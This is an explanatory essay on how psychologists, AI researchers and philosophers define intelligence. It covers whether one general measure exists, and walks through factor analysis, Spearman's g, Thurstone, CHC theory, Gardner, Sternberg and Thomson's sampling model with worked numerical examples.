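# Definitions of intelligence across disciplines, and whether a single general measure exists

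## What a definition and a measure of intelligence must do

Intelligence usually means whatever enables a person, an animal or a machine to reason, learn and solve problems. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful test of it in France in 1905, and psychologists have measured it in people ever since. Biologists, computer scientists and physicists have added their own definitions, but none has won general acceptance. Some authors nevertheless hold that intelligence, properly defined, is a single quantity, and that every system from a bird to a computer program has some amount of it.

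People can agree on every fact about a raven, a chess program and a ten-year-old child and still disagree about which is the most intelligent, because they define intelligence differently. The raven hides food in many places and finds it again. The program beats every human player at chess but can do nothing else. The child would lose to the program and could not find the raven's food, but can read, hold a conversation and learn the rules of a new game in an evening. Someone who defines intelligence as success at a hard mental task will choose the program, while someone who defines it as the capacity to learn unfamiliar things will choose the child. Someone who defines it as successful adaptation to one's surroundings has no reason to rank the raven below either of the others.

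What people count as intelligence also changes over time. People long treated chess as a proxy for thinking, but did so much less after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

Comparing the intelligence of a raven and a chess program requires a definition, because people have not agreed on what to count. *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025) reports an argument by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that the Wright brothers never had to define flying to build better aeroplanes, and that nobody has to define intelligence to see that AI models are improving. This argument works for successive versions of one kind of machine. The Wrights could also count minutes in the air and miles covered, and nobody disputed those units.

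### What the experts have said

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, in which fourteen leading investigators set out their views. Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses", judged by truth or fact. Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and Rudolf Pintner with the ability to adapt to relatively new situations. Lewis Terman equated it with abstract thinking and warned against defining it solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale.

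Two years later Edwin Boring did more or less that in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, writing that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, call the definition empty and circular. Boring himself called it narrow and offered it as a starting point that psychologists could extend once further observation allowed.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 and got 24 definitions from 24 experts. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, report that the editors used a framework of 55 categories to sort the answers, and suggest that expert opinion may have grown further apart since 1921. Sternberg and Kaufman observe that learning and adaptation were prominent both times, while metacognition, the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, was a new emphasis in 1986.

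The best-known statement of agreement appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book on intelligence and class in America. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted the statement, and 52 academics signed it. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. It also says that different types of intelligence tests "all measure the same intelligence".

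The 52 signatures on *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) are weak evidence of agreement on its definition of intelligence. According to figures Gottfredson published with a later reprint, she invited 131 people to sign, and 100 replied by the deadline. Of the 48 who declined, 7 thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons, including dislike of the format and fear for their funding. Only four objected to its conception of intelligence. But the signatories could not revise the text, so they had to accept or reject it as a whole, and most of its 25 points concern heredity, group differences and the practical value of test scores.

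The largest collection, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), contains 18 definitions from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, find three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat learning and understanding as implicit in this definition, since an agent without them would not succeed across such a range.

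That summary is closer to the AI researchers' definitions in the collection than to the psychologists'. Nine of the 18 definitions from AI researchers use the word "goal" or "subgoal", compared with two of the 35 from psychologists, who more often list mental activities such as judgement, memory and abstraction. A definition based on results and one based on mental activity can classify the same system differently. The chess program gets results, but people disagree about whether it exercises judgement. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, likewise describes machines as generally considered to behave intelligently without being intelligent.

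The listed definitions also disagree in other ways. The psychologist Anne Anastasi called intelligence a composite of several functions, whereas the 1994 statement describes one general capability. Some AI researchers, such as Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, include limited time or resources in their definitions, but most others leave them out. Which abilities count also depends on who decides. Sternberg and Kaufman report that in Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, particularly in social relationships. They also describe a study in San Jose, California, in which ranking ethnic groups by their children's school performance gave the same order as ranking them by how closely the parents' idea of intelligence matched the teachers'.

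None of this has stopped research. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), an exchange among three psychologists, Richard Haier argues that the field has had enough agreement for a century of progress, and that definitions of "atom" and "gene" changed as findings came in. This is a fair defence of research on people, but it does not show that the same working definition will apply to ravens and computer programs.

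### Definitions for people and machines together

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) object that the 1994 definition is mostly a list of examples. They instead define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully through perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition for artificial systems is the same, except that computational algorithms replace those processes. Each definition also has an operational version, which specifies a measurement by replacing the goal with a novel standardised task whose answers scorers can mark objectively as right or wrong.

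Novelty is the most important part of this definition. Gignac and Szodorai cite two students who learned to repeat strings of 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, when a typical adult manages about seven. Other studies found that training on digits did not improve memory even for letters. Gignac and Szodorai call this kind of performance expertise, and by their definition the chess program has expertise as well. They concluded that AI systems had so far shown achievement and expertise more than intelligence. That conclusion was about the systems of early 2024, and it could be different for newer systems under the same definition.

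The novelty requirement, however, is hard to apply. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that current AI systems are trained on so much data that nobody can easily tell how closely it resembles a given test. Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions.

Chen chooses between such proposals using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Wang (2019) had already adapted for AI in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. A good definition stays close to ordinary use, is exact, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as the other three criteria allow. Defining intelligence as a person's 100-metre sprint time would be exact and simple but unrelated to what people mean by the word. Some distance from ordinary use is acceptable if it helps science,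 as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

Carnap's work on probability is a more awkward precedent. He concluded that people had been using "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could also turn out to refer to separate things that no broader concept covers.

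### Definition, test, score and mechanism

People arguing about intelligence often confuse four things. A definition states what the word means. A test is a procedure, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker completes patterns of shapes. A score is the number the test produces. The mechanism is whatever in the brain or machine produces the performance.

Dutch test results show why a score is not the same as the ability itself. In his exchange with Haier and colleagues, James Flynn notes that the average score on Raven's test in the Netherlands was 80 in 1952, against 100 in 1982. Taken literally, a score of 80 would put the average Dutchman of 1952 not far above the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is absurd. Flynn attributes the rise to the country giving more weight to the kind of logic that schools teach and the test rewards.

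Mechanisms are even harder to infer from scores. The psychologist Donald Hebb distinguished Intelligence A, a person's innate potential, from Intelligence B, how the brain functions after development. Later writers added Intelligence C for what the tests measure. Researchers have tried to trace C back to A. Sternberg and Kaufman describe two studies that found correlations of about 0.4 between IQ and the speed of nerve signals in the arm, but one of the researchers and a colleague later failed to replicate the result. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* stresses that even a solid correlation would not establish the direction of causation.

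Two systems can also earn the same score by different means. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates that a table for 100-word conversations would need about 10^400 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and assigns it practically zero intelligence because it stores every answer separately. Vastola imagines a similar book that contains the best response to any situation, and calls it obviously intelligent. Choi's definition takes the mechanism into account, while Vastola at this point judges only by results, though he goes on to argue that physical constraints belong in the definition.

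### What kind of number a score is

How much information a number carries depends on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but a zero set by convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, has equal steps and a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice 10 kilograms whatever the unit.

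IQ is not a ratio scale. Test makers set the average at 100 and express each result as a distance from it, relative to the spread of scores among human test-takers, so an IQ of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. This procedure ranks people within a group, but it does not establish that five points mean the same amount of ability at every level. That is a further assumption, and it is weakest where the human comparison group is no guide. Chen remarks that a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for an AI system but look trivial on the human scale.

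A claim that one system is ten times as intelligent as another needs a ratio scale. Choi offers one for any physical system, which he calls intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

N(S) is the number of independent outputs that system S can produce, meaning outputs that nobody could predict from one another, and C(S) is the length in bits of the shortest adequate specification of S. A rock has at most one output, so it scores zero, because the logarithm of one is zero. A simple logic gate has two outputs and takes about four bits to specify, so it scores about log₂(2)/4, or 1/4. The scale therefore has a true zero and applies to any system. But Choi states that both N and C depend on the domain and the level of description. A brain measured by the sentences it produces counts as a different system from the same brain measured by how its proteins fold. The formula can score a raven on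 finding food and a program on chess, but it has no rule for combining the scores into one.

### Three questions inside one

"Is there a single general measure of intelligence?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists derive a general factor from this pattern. The correlations are imperfect, as Thorndike insisted in 1921, and they describe how people in a population differ from one another. They do not establish whether the same abilities go together across species or across programs. Boring made this point about animals, writing that a maze measures some special ability of a rat and cannot count as an intelligence test until observed correlations connect it with one.

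*Can unlike abilities be combined without arbitrary weights?* Chen compares an IQ score to a decathlon, in which the organisers decide how many points a jump is worth against a throw. Vastola repeats a related analogy from the physicist Max Tegmark, an imaginary "athletic quotient" whose top scorer would win gold in every Olympic sport. Invented scores out of 100 on three tasks illustrate the difficulty.

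| | Finding hidden objects | Chess | Retelling a story | Total, equal weights | Total, 80% on hidden objects | Total, 80% on chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 72 | 9 |
| Chess program | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 10 | 80 |
| Child | 40 | 20 | 90 | 50 | 43 | 29 |

(In the last two columns, each remaining task has a weight of 10%.) Each of the three systems ranks first under some set of weights. The order of two systems doesn't depend on the weights only if one does at least as well as the other on every task, and no pair in the table meets that condition.

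For people, Thorndike proposed setting the weights so that the total best predicts some outcome, such as success in school. The weights are then no longer arbitrary for anyone who accepts that outcome, but success in school can't be used to set weights for ravens. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, averages performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

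*Is there a physical quantity that tracks intelligence?* Temperature is an encouraging precedent. People could tell warmer from colder long before thermometers gave them numbers, and physicists later connected those numbers with the motion of molecules. If some flow of energy, or number of results per joule, rose and fell with intelligence as dependably, it would supply units and a true zero, and nobody would have to choose weights. People came to trust thermometers because the readings agreed with cases they could already order by touch. A physical measure of intelligence would also have to agree with the clear cases, because measuring energy exactly does not by itself establish that the energy measures intelligence.

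A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. For instance, people's test scores could correlate strongly without any physical quantity underlying them, and a physical quantity could track brain size across animals but be irrelevant to a chess program.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) names two general positions on whether a single measure of intelligence can exist. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is one capacity that can be measured across all systems. Intelligence pluralism is the view that intelligence is several capacities, tied to their contexts, that no single measure can rank.

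A realist can treat a crow caching food, a chimpanzee using a tool and a program playing chess as better or worse approximations to one underlying process. Oldenburg and colleagues offer the desert ant as a counterexample. It finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that suits a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same problem, path planning under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is the observer's description, and that the ant has no such problem.

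A problem with pluralism is that if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, nearly every living thing qualifies and the word no longer distinguishes anything. It is also possible to rank some species without accepting all of realism. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes the work of the psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who holds that people differ from other animals by "an overall general capacity difference". His view would rank the child above the raven but would not change the chess program's position. Many researchers hold views between pluralism and realism. A researcher can believe that there is a single underlying capacity and still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a measure that covers them all.

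## How many dimensions human test scores have

People are the only group for which psychologists have enough test results to check whether one score can summarize many. Almost all pairs of mental tests correlate positively, even pairs as different as vocabulary and repeating strings of digits. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores agree. It is 1 when two tests place everyone in the same relative position, 0 when a person's score on one does not help predict their score on the other, and negative when high scorers on one tend to be low scorers on the other. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the scores of 217 adults in Ecuador on 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Even the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued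 for separate mental abilities, accepted the general finding. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1934), he invited readers to list "stunts" as varied as they pleased, provided that each took cleverness and did not depend mainly on muscle. He wrote that it would be quite difficult to find two with a negative correlation.

### How factor analysis extracts a general factor

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations and looks for a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could produce them. The simplest version has one, the general factor or g. It treats a person's score on any test as a weighted amount of g plus a remainder that is unrelated to g and to the other tests:

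score on test i = aᵢ × g + remainder

The weight aᵢ is the test's loading. If the scores and g are all on a standard scale, with the same average and the same spread, the loading is also the correlation between the test and g. Two tests then correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Four invented tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give these correlations:

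| | Vocabulary (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) | Patterns (0.6) | Digit span (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

A psychologist sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. For vocabulary, this means multiplying its correlations with arithmetic and patterns, dividing by the correlation between those two, and taking the square root:

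√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

The loadings of arithmetic and patterns each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel and leave the square of vocabulary's loading. The same procedure gives the other three loadings.

Four loadings have to account for six correlations here, so the model can fail. The English psychologist Charles Spearman, who invented the method, devised a check called the tetrad difference. It splits four tests into two pairs, multiplies the correlations within the pairs, and subtracts the product for a different split:

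0.56 × 0.30 − 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168 − 0.168 = 0

The remaining split, 0.40 × 0.42, also gives 0.168, so one factor is enough. Suppose instead that the vocabulary and arithmetic tests both had long written instructions, which favoured fast readers and raised the correlation between the two tests to 0.70. The tetrad difference would be 0.042. Vocabulary's loading, calculated with the formula above, would be 0.89 using arithmetic but still 0.8 using digit span in its place. The table would then need a second factor.

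The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance (the spread of people's scores) that g accounts for. The four squares are 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25, which average 0.435, so g accounts for 43.5% of the variance in the four tests. Narrower abilities and measurement error account for the other 56.5%. Real tests give similar results. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, the psychologist Patrick Kyllonen puts the general factor's share at 30 to 70% of the variance in any one test.

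### Spearman's one factor and Thurstone's seven

Spearman published the first analysis of this kind in 1904. He measured how finely children could tell apart musical tones, weights and shades of grey, and compared the results with their school marks or with other people's opinion of their intelligence. At a preparatory school where he tested 33 boys, marks in Classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French, 0.70 with marks in mathematics and 0.66 with the ability to tell two tones apart. Apart from a few ties, each subject correlated most with Classics, then with French, English and mathematics. A single factor produces this kind of order, which also appears in the invented table above, where the values in each row fall from left to right.

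Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate wholly because they share "some common fundamental Function". His data on four school subjects only roughly fit this conclusion under the tetrad check, which he developed later. The check compares three products of pairs of correlations, which would be equal if there were a single factor. Here they are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, but with so few boys the difference could be due to chance.

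Spearman's boldest claim, that whatever measures of intelligence have in common is identical to whatever measures of sensory discrimination have in common, had weaker support. Imprecise measurement lowers correlations, so he devised a correction for it. Among 24 village children in Berkshire, the two kinds of measures had an average correlation of only 0.38, which the correction raised to 1.01. A second method gave 1.04 when applied one way and 0.96 when applied another. He based his claim on the average, which was almost exactly 1. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the figures of 1.01 and 1.04 are a sign that the corrections were rough. The marks he analyzed also contained an exception to the one-factor rule, since two Latin exercises shared something with each other that they did not share with two French ones.

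Thurstone thought such exceptions were normal. He argued that tetrad differences rarely come to zero unless the investigator has chosen tests with only one thing in common, or has thrown out the tests that kept them from doing so. Stephenson had worked out some fifteen thousand tetrad differences by hand for a set of twenty tests, which then served as support for the single factor. Thurstone reanalysed the set and needed two factors, with verbal and perceptual tests in separate clusters. In 1938, with a broader set of tests and a larger group of college students, he found seven "primary mental abilities", which Kyllonen lists as verbal comprehension, word fluency, number facility, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

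Thurstone also pointed out that a table of correlations determines how many factors are necessary but not which ones, and better data cannot remove this problem. He compared it to describing the motion of a particle, which a physicist can do with one arrow or with separate components along the x, y and z axes. A psychologist can likewise describe the same scores with one large general factor and some small ones, or with several factors of similar size that run through the clusters of tests. Thurstone added that the large factor changes with the choice of tests. A battery of perceptual tests and a battery of verbal tests can each have a single common factor, and he saw no statistical reason to call one factor general and the other special.

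Thurstone's seven abilities were correlated, however. People with a good vocabulary also tended to be better at spatial problems, so other researchers could apply factor analysis again, to the correlations between the factors, and get a general factor above them. Spearman's and Thurstone's results then fit into one hierarchy, in which a test score depends on a general factor, a narrower group factor and something specific to the test.

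### Fluid and crystallised intelligence, and Carroll's three levels

Raymond Cattell, a student of Spearman's, divided general intelligence in two. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skill people gain through education and experience. Cattell and his student John Horn published evidence for the division in 1966. The two abilities correlate strongly, but fluid intelligence peaks earlier in life. A 25-year-old may therefore have the same total score as a 65-year-old, but with a higher fluid score and a lower crystallised one. Horn later extended the scheme to eight broad abilities, derived from about 80 narrow ones.

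The American psychologist John Carroll carried out the largest survey, reanalysing more than 460 sets of test results with a single method in *Human cognitive abilities* (1993). He arranged the factors in three levels, with narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and g at the top. Each broad ability covered between 4 and 14 narrow ones. The survey is so large that the general pattern is unlikely to be an accident of a few sets of tests. The exact list of abilities is less certain, because Carroll decided which factors from different studies were the same largely by his own informed judgement of their content.

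CHC theory, named after Cattell, Horn and Carroll, combines the two schemes and underlies most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists eight broad abilities as typical:

| Broad ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Working out the rule behind a series of shapes |
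| Comprehension–knowledge (crystallised) | Explaining what a word means |
| Working memory | Repeating a string of digits backwards |
| Learning efficiency | Learning which name belongs to which picture |
| Retrieval fluency | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |
| Visual processing | Recognising a shape after someone has turned it round |
| Auditory processing | Telling similar speech sounds apart |
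| Processing speed | Finding matching symbols quickly |

Researchers used to count learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as one ability but split them when evidence suggested that they were distinct. According to the review *Giftedness*, a later version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, including reading and writing. Kyllonen reports criticism that such lists have grown with too little justification. Teachers and school psychologists like detailed profiles of pupils, but scores for separate abilities overlap so much, and are often so unreliable, that the data support fewer scores than test reports usually contain. The number of dimensions therefore depends on how finely psychologists divide abilities, and one, about ten and about 80 can all be correct descriptions of the same scores.

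### Whether the top level is necessary

The name "CHC theory" suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how the test author Richard Woodcock agreed on the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999, mainly because two tests in development needed a common vocabulary. The label soon irritated both men. Horn rejected the top level, g, which he regarded as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll thought that g might well reflect something biological, but conceded that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact". Cattell took a position between theirs, proposing several general capacities, such as fluid reasoning, memory and speed, instead of one. McGrew, who worked with Horn and Carroll for years, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

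McGrew also completed an analysis that he and Carroll had begun in May 2003, a few weeks before Carroll died. It covered the scores of 1,618 Americans aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests. All 46 tests loaded on g, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and 35 loaded at 0.5 or higher. McGrew also found ten broad factors. He concludes that Carroll's model describes the data better than Horn's.

That conclusion does not rule out Horn's view. Horn accepted that the broad abilities correlate with one another, and a model that lets them correlate freely can reproduce any correlations that a single factor above them would. When the general factor fits, it summarizes those correlations more simply. That is a good reason to use it in a model, but it does not settle whether g is an ability in its own right.

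A third position, associated with the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson, accepts the top level but identifies it with fluid intelligence. The evidence for this is mixed. Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds (2020), in *Beyond individual intelligence tests*, combined six test batteries taken by nearly 4,000 young people and could not statistically distinguish fluid intelligence from g. In McGrew's data, however, crystallised intelligence had a higher loading on g (0.89) than fluid intelligence (0.83). Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than “just 1 g”?*, describe this kind of conflict as a paradox in the wider literature, where fluid intelligence is usually the broad ability closest to g, but the individual tests with the highest loadings are usually tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. They propose a new solution with two general factors.

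Another criticism is that the evidence for CHC theory is circular. The Woodcock–Johnson test developers designed the tests to fit the theory, then used the results to confirm it. McGrew grants that this was a fair complaint about the early years. The six-battery study is a partial answer because it also used other publishers' tests, and by McGrew's account it supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests.

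### Whether g changes with the tests or the country

If Thurstone was right that the large factor changes with the choice of tests, batteries by different designers should yield different versions of g. Robert Thorndike, whose father took part in the 1921 symposium, examined part of this question in 1987 by inserting 17 tests, one at a time, into six different batteries and comparing their loadings on g. The correlations between the loadings in any two batteries ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. Other researchers kept the tests the same and varied the method of factor analysis, and their versions of g correlated at 0.93 or more. This second result is weak evidence because a 1938 theorem already implies that any two positively weighted totals of the same positively correlated scores will be nearly identical if there are many scores.

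Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, devised a harder test using three batteries by different designers, with 42 tests in all and none shared between batteries. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised non-verbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was the widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The 436 adults who took all three came from a study of twins raised apart, and many of those who weren't twins were the twins' spouses. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Wendy Johnson and two co-authors reported a replication with five batteries.

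These results count heavily against Thurstone's claim, at least for broad batteries, but they are less sweeping than a correlation of 1.00 suggests. The correlations are between estimated factors, from which the analysis has removed measurement error and the narrower abilities, so a person's actual totals on the three batteries would agree less closely. The batteries' designers also had similar ideas about what a mental test looks like. To save time, the researchers left out several tests from one battery, including those of originality, drawing and hearing, so the study could not show whether these measure the same g. Johnson and colleagues say the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warn against calling the rest noise, because parts of it also correlate across batteries.

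Most of this evidence came from rich countries. *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that Carroll's data sets were published between 1925 and 1987 and came mainly from North America and Europe, so a critic could suspect that g reflects Western schooling. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) looked for data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised, where this suspicion was most likely to prove correct. They found 97 usable data sets from 31 countries in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, covering about 50,000 people. The usual summary is that 94 of the 97 yielded g.

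*Is intelligence just a Western concept*, Russell Warne's article for the intelligence-test company RIOT IQ, reports that a single factor was enough from the start in 71 of the 97 sets. The other 26 needed more than one, and 23 of these gave a general factor when the researchers analysed the factors themselves. These 23 are weaker evidence, because a few factors that all correlate positively will almost always yield one general factor at the next step. The 71 sets count strongly against the idea that the positive manifold is peculiar to Western populations, although someone still had to bring a test and persuade people to take it, and test-taking is itself a practice that spread with schooling.

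Recent large studies mostly take g for granted. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* (2026) derived g from 12 scores for 31,897 people aged 46 to 83 in the UK Biobank, a British health database, and related it to measurements of the body and brain. Its sample is more than seventy times as large as that of *Just one g*, but it was not designed to compare g with a model like Horn's. About 91% of the participants were British, so the study also adds little to the evidence from other cultures.

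### Gardner and Sternberg

The best-known critics of g say that the tests leave out too much. Howard Gardner of Harvard University argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added a naturalist intelligence, for recognising plants, animals and other features of nature. Most of his evidence came from outside psychometrics. For example, a stroke can destroy a person's speech and leave musical ability intact, and some people with severe general disabilities have one extraordinary talent. Such cases establish that parts of the mind can fail or excel separately, but not that the parts vary independently across the population, which a denial of g requires. People who are better at one ability may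 still tend to be better at the others.

Spearman's 1904 data included musical talent, one of Gardner's intelligences. It correlated 0.63 with Classics and 0.40 with the ability to tell tones apart, whereas a separate musical ability should have correlated most with telling tones apart and hardly at all with Classics. The sample was a small group of schoolboys who all took music lessons. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested the theory more directly by giving 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of purely cognitive abilities, such as the linguistic and spatial ones, loaded strongly on a general factor. Tests that also depended on the senses, movement or personality loaded less strongly, so Gardner was closest to being right about the abilities that conventional intelligence tests leave out. He objected to measuring his intelligences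 with short standardised tests, but without such tests it is harder to check his claim that they are independent. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* describes the theory as still disputed for lack of evidence.

Robert Sternberg's 1985 triarchic theory divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. He argues that school and IQ tests measure mostly analytical ability. He cites research on Brazilian street children who did arithmetic reliably when selling goods but failed at similar sums in a school format. Sternberg also wrote a test with separate sections for the three abilities. In 2001, he and his colleagues reported that a model with three corresponding factors fit the results of more than 3,000 students in the United States, Finland and Spain.

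Nathan Brody reanalysed results from Sternberg's test in 2003 and found that the three scores correlated with one another and with conventional measures of g. The creative score was about as closely related to g as the analytical score, and the practical score was less closely related. Sternberg's group later found that adding creative and practical tests to school grades and the SAT, the standard admissions test, improved predictions of American students' first-year college grades. This result favours Sternberg's view, but a test can improve a prediction and still overlap with g. The evidence supports the view that practical and creative skills are partly distinct abilities, but not that all three abilities are independent.

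Some of the abilities Gardner emphasised have since entered the CHC scheme. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* includes the skilled use of one's body among the broad abilities, and McGrew mentions a proposal to add emotional intelligence. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which abilities should be called "intelligence", which correlations cannot settle.

### Differences between people

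All of these findings concern differences between people, so they do not measure an amount of something inside any one person. A correlation uses only each person's distance from the group's average. Adding ten points to everyone's score on the four invented tests would not change the correlations, the loadings or the 43.5% figure. For the same reason, an analysis of Dutch scores on Raven's test from 1952 alone, or from 1982 alone, could not reveal the 20-point rise between those years.

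Factor analysis also does not detect abilities that everyone shares equally. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation or recognise a friend's face. These are difficult feats, but they contribute to g only to the extent that some people are better at them than others. Similarly, the 43.5% figure means that differences in g account for that share of the differences in people's scores, not that g makes up 43.5% of what a person uses to define a word. A person tested alone, or a single chess program, has scores but no correlations between them, and therefore no general factor.

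*Intelligence and Cognitive Development* points out that a factor also need not correspond to any one mental process. Carroll took a lack of correlation between two abilities as a sign that different processes lay behind them, but he was much more cautious about inferring a shared process from a correlation.

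## What the general factor in test scores is

When every correlation in a table of test scores is positive, a pattern called the positive manifold, factor analysis produces a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) stresses that this is a mathematical necessity, so the factor is no evidence for anything beyond the correlations themselves. Neither the correlations nor the factor establishes that people who do well on many tests have more of a single general ability, which they use on all of them.

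The general factor (g) does not by itself show that test scores have a common cause. A common cause would produce positive correlations between scores, but so might other arrangements of causes. Even a common cause need not be an ability. A better blood supply to the brain, for instance, might raise all of a person's scores without being something the person uses to solve problems. Kovacs and Conway give the example of John, who has a better vocabulary than most people and is therefore probably better than most at rotating shapes in his head. It does not follow that he uses the same ability for both. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, also wrote that it is "not a mental or cognitive process", and looked for its source in a general property of the brain, such as the speed of mental operations.

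### Thomson's many small causes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson worked out the first alternative explanation in 1914, using dice. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, treated the totals of certain dice as scores on ten tests. Of his 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each and 36 counted towards several, but none counted towards more than five, so they had no general factor. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's check for a general factor at that time was to correlate the columns of the correlation table with one another. He took an average close to 1 as proof, and Thomson's dice gave 1.04. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction, because the mathematics did not settle the question.

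Thomson had decided by hand which dice the tests would share, and Spearman compared this to prearranging cards and coins. A later version, which Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, explains at length, leaves the sharing to chance. It assumes that the mind has a large number N of small independent processes, which Thomson called bonds. One test uses a random share p₁ of them and another a random share p₂, so they probably have p₁p₂N bonds in common. If a score is the sum of the bonds that a test uses, and all bonds vary equally between people, the correlation is the number of common bonds divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

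r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

This formula reproduces the table of four invented tests in the previous section. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, and the vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern and digit-span tests use 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400 bonds and arithmetic 4,900, with about 3,136 in common, so their correlation is 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56, as in the table. The other five correlations also match because each test's share of the bonds is the square of its loading, so the tetrad differences are again zero. Yet only about 282 bonds, fewer than 3% of the total, are used by all four tests. Spearman would interpret 0.64 as the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that is due to g, while Thomson would interpret it as the share of the mind's bonds that the vocabulary test uses.

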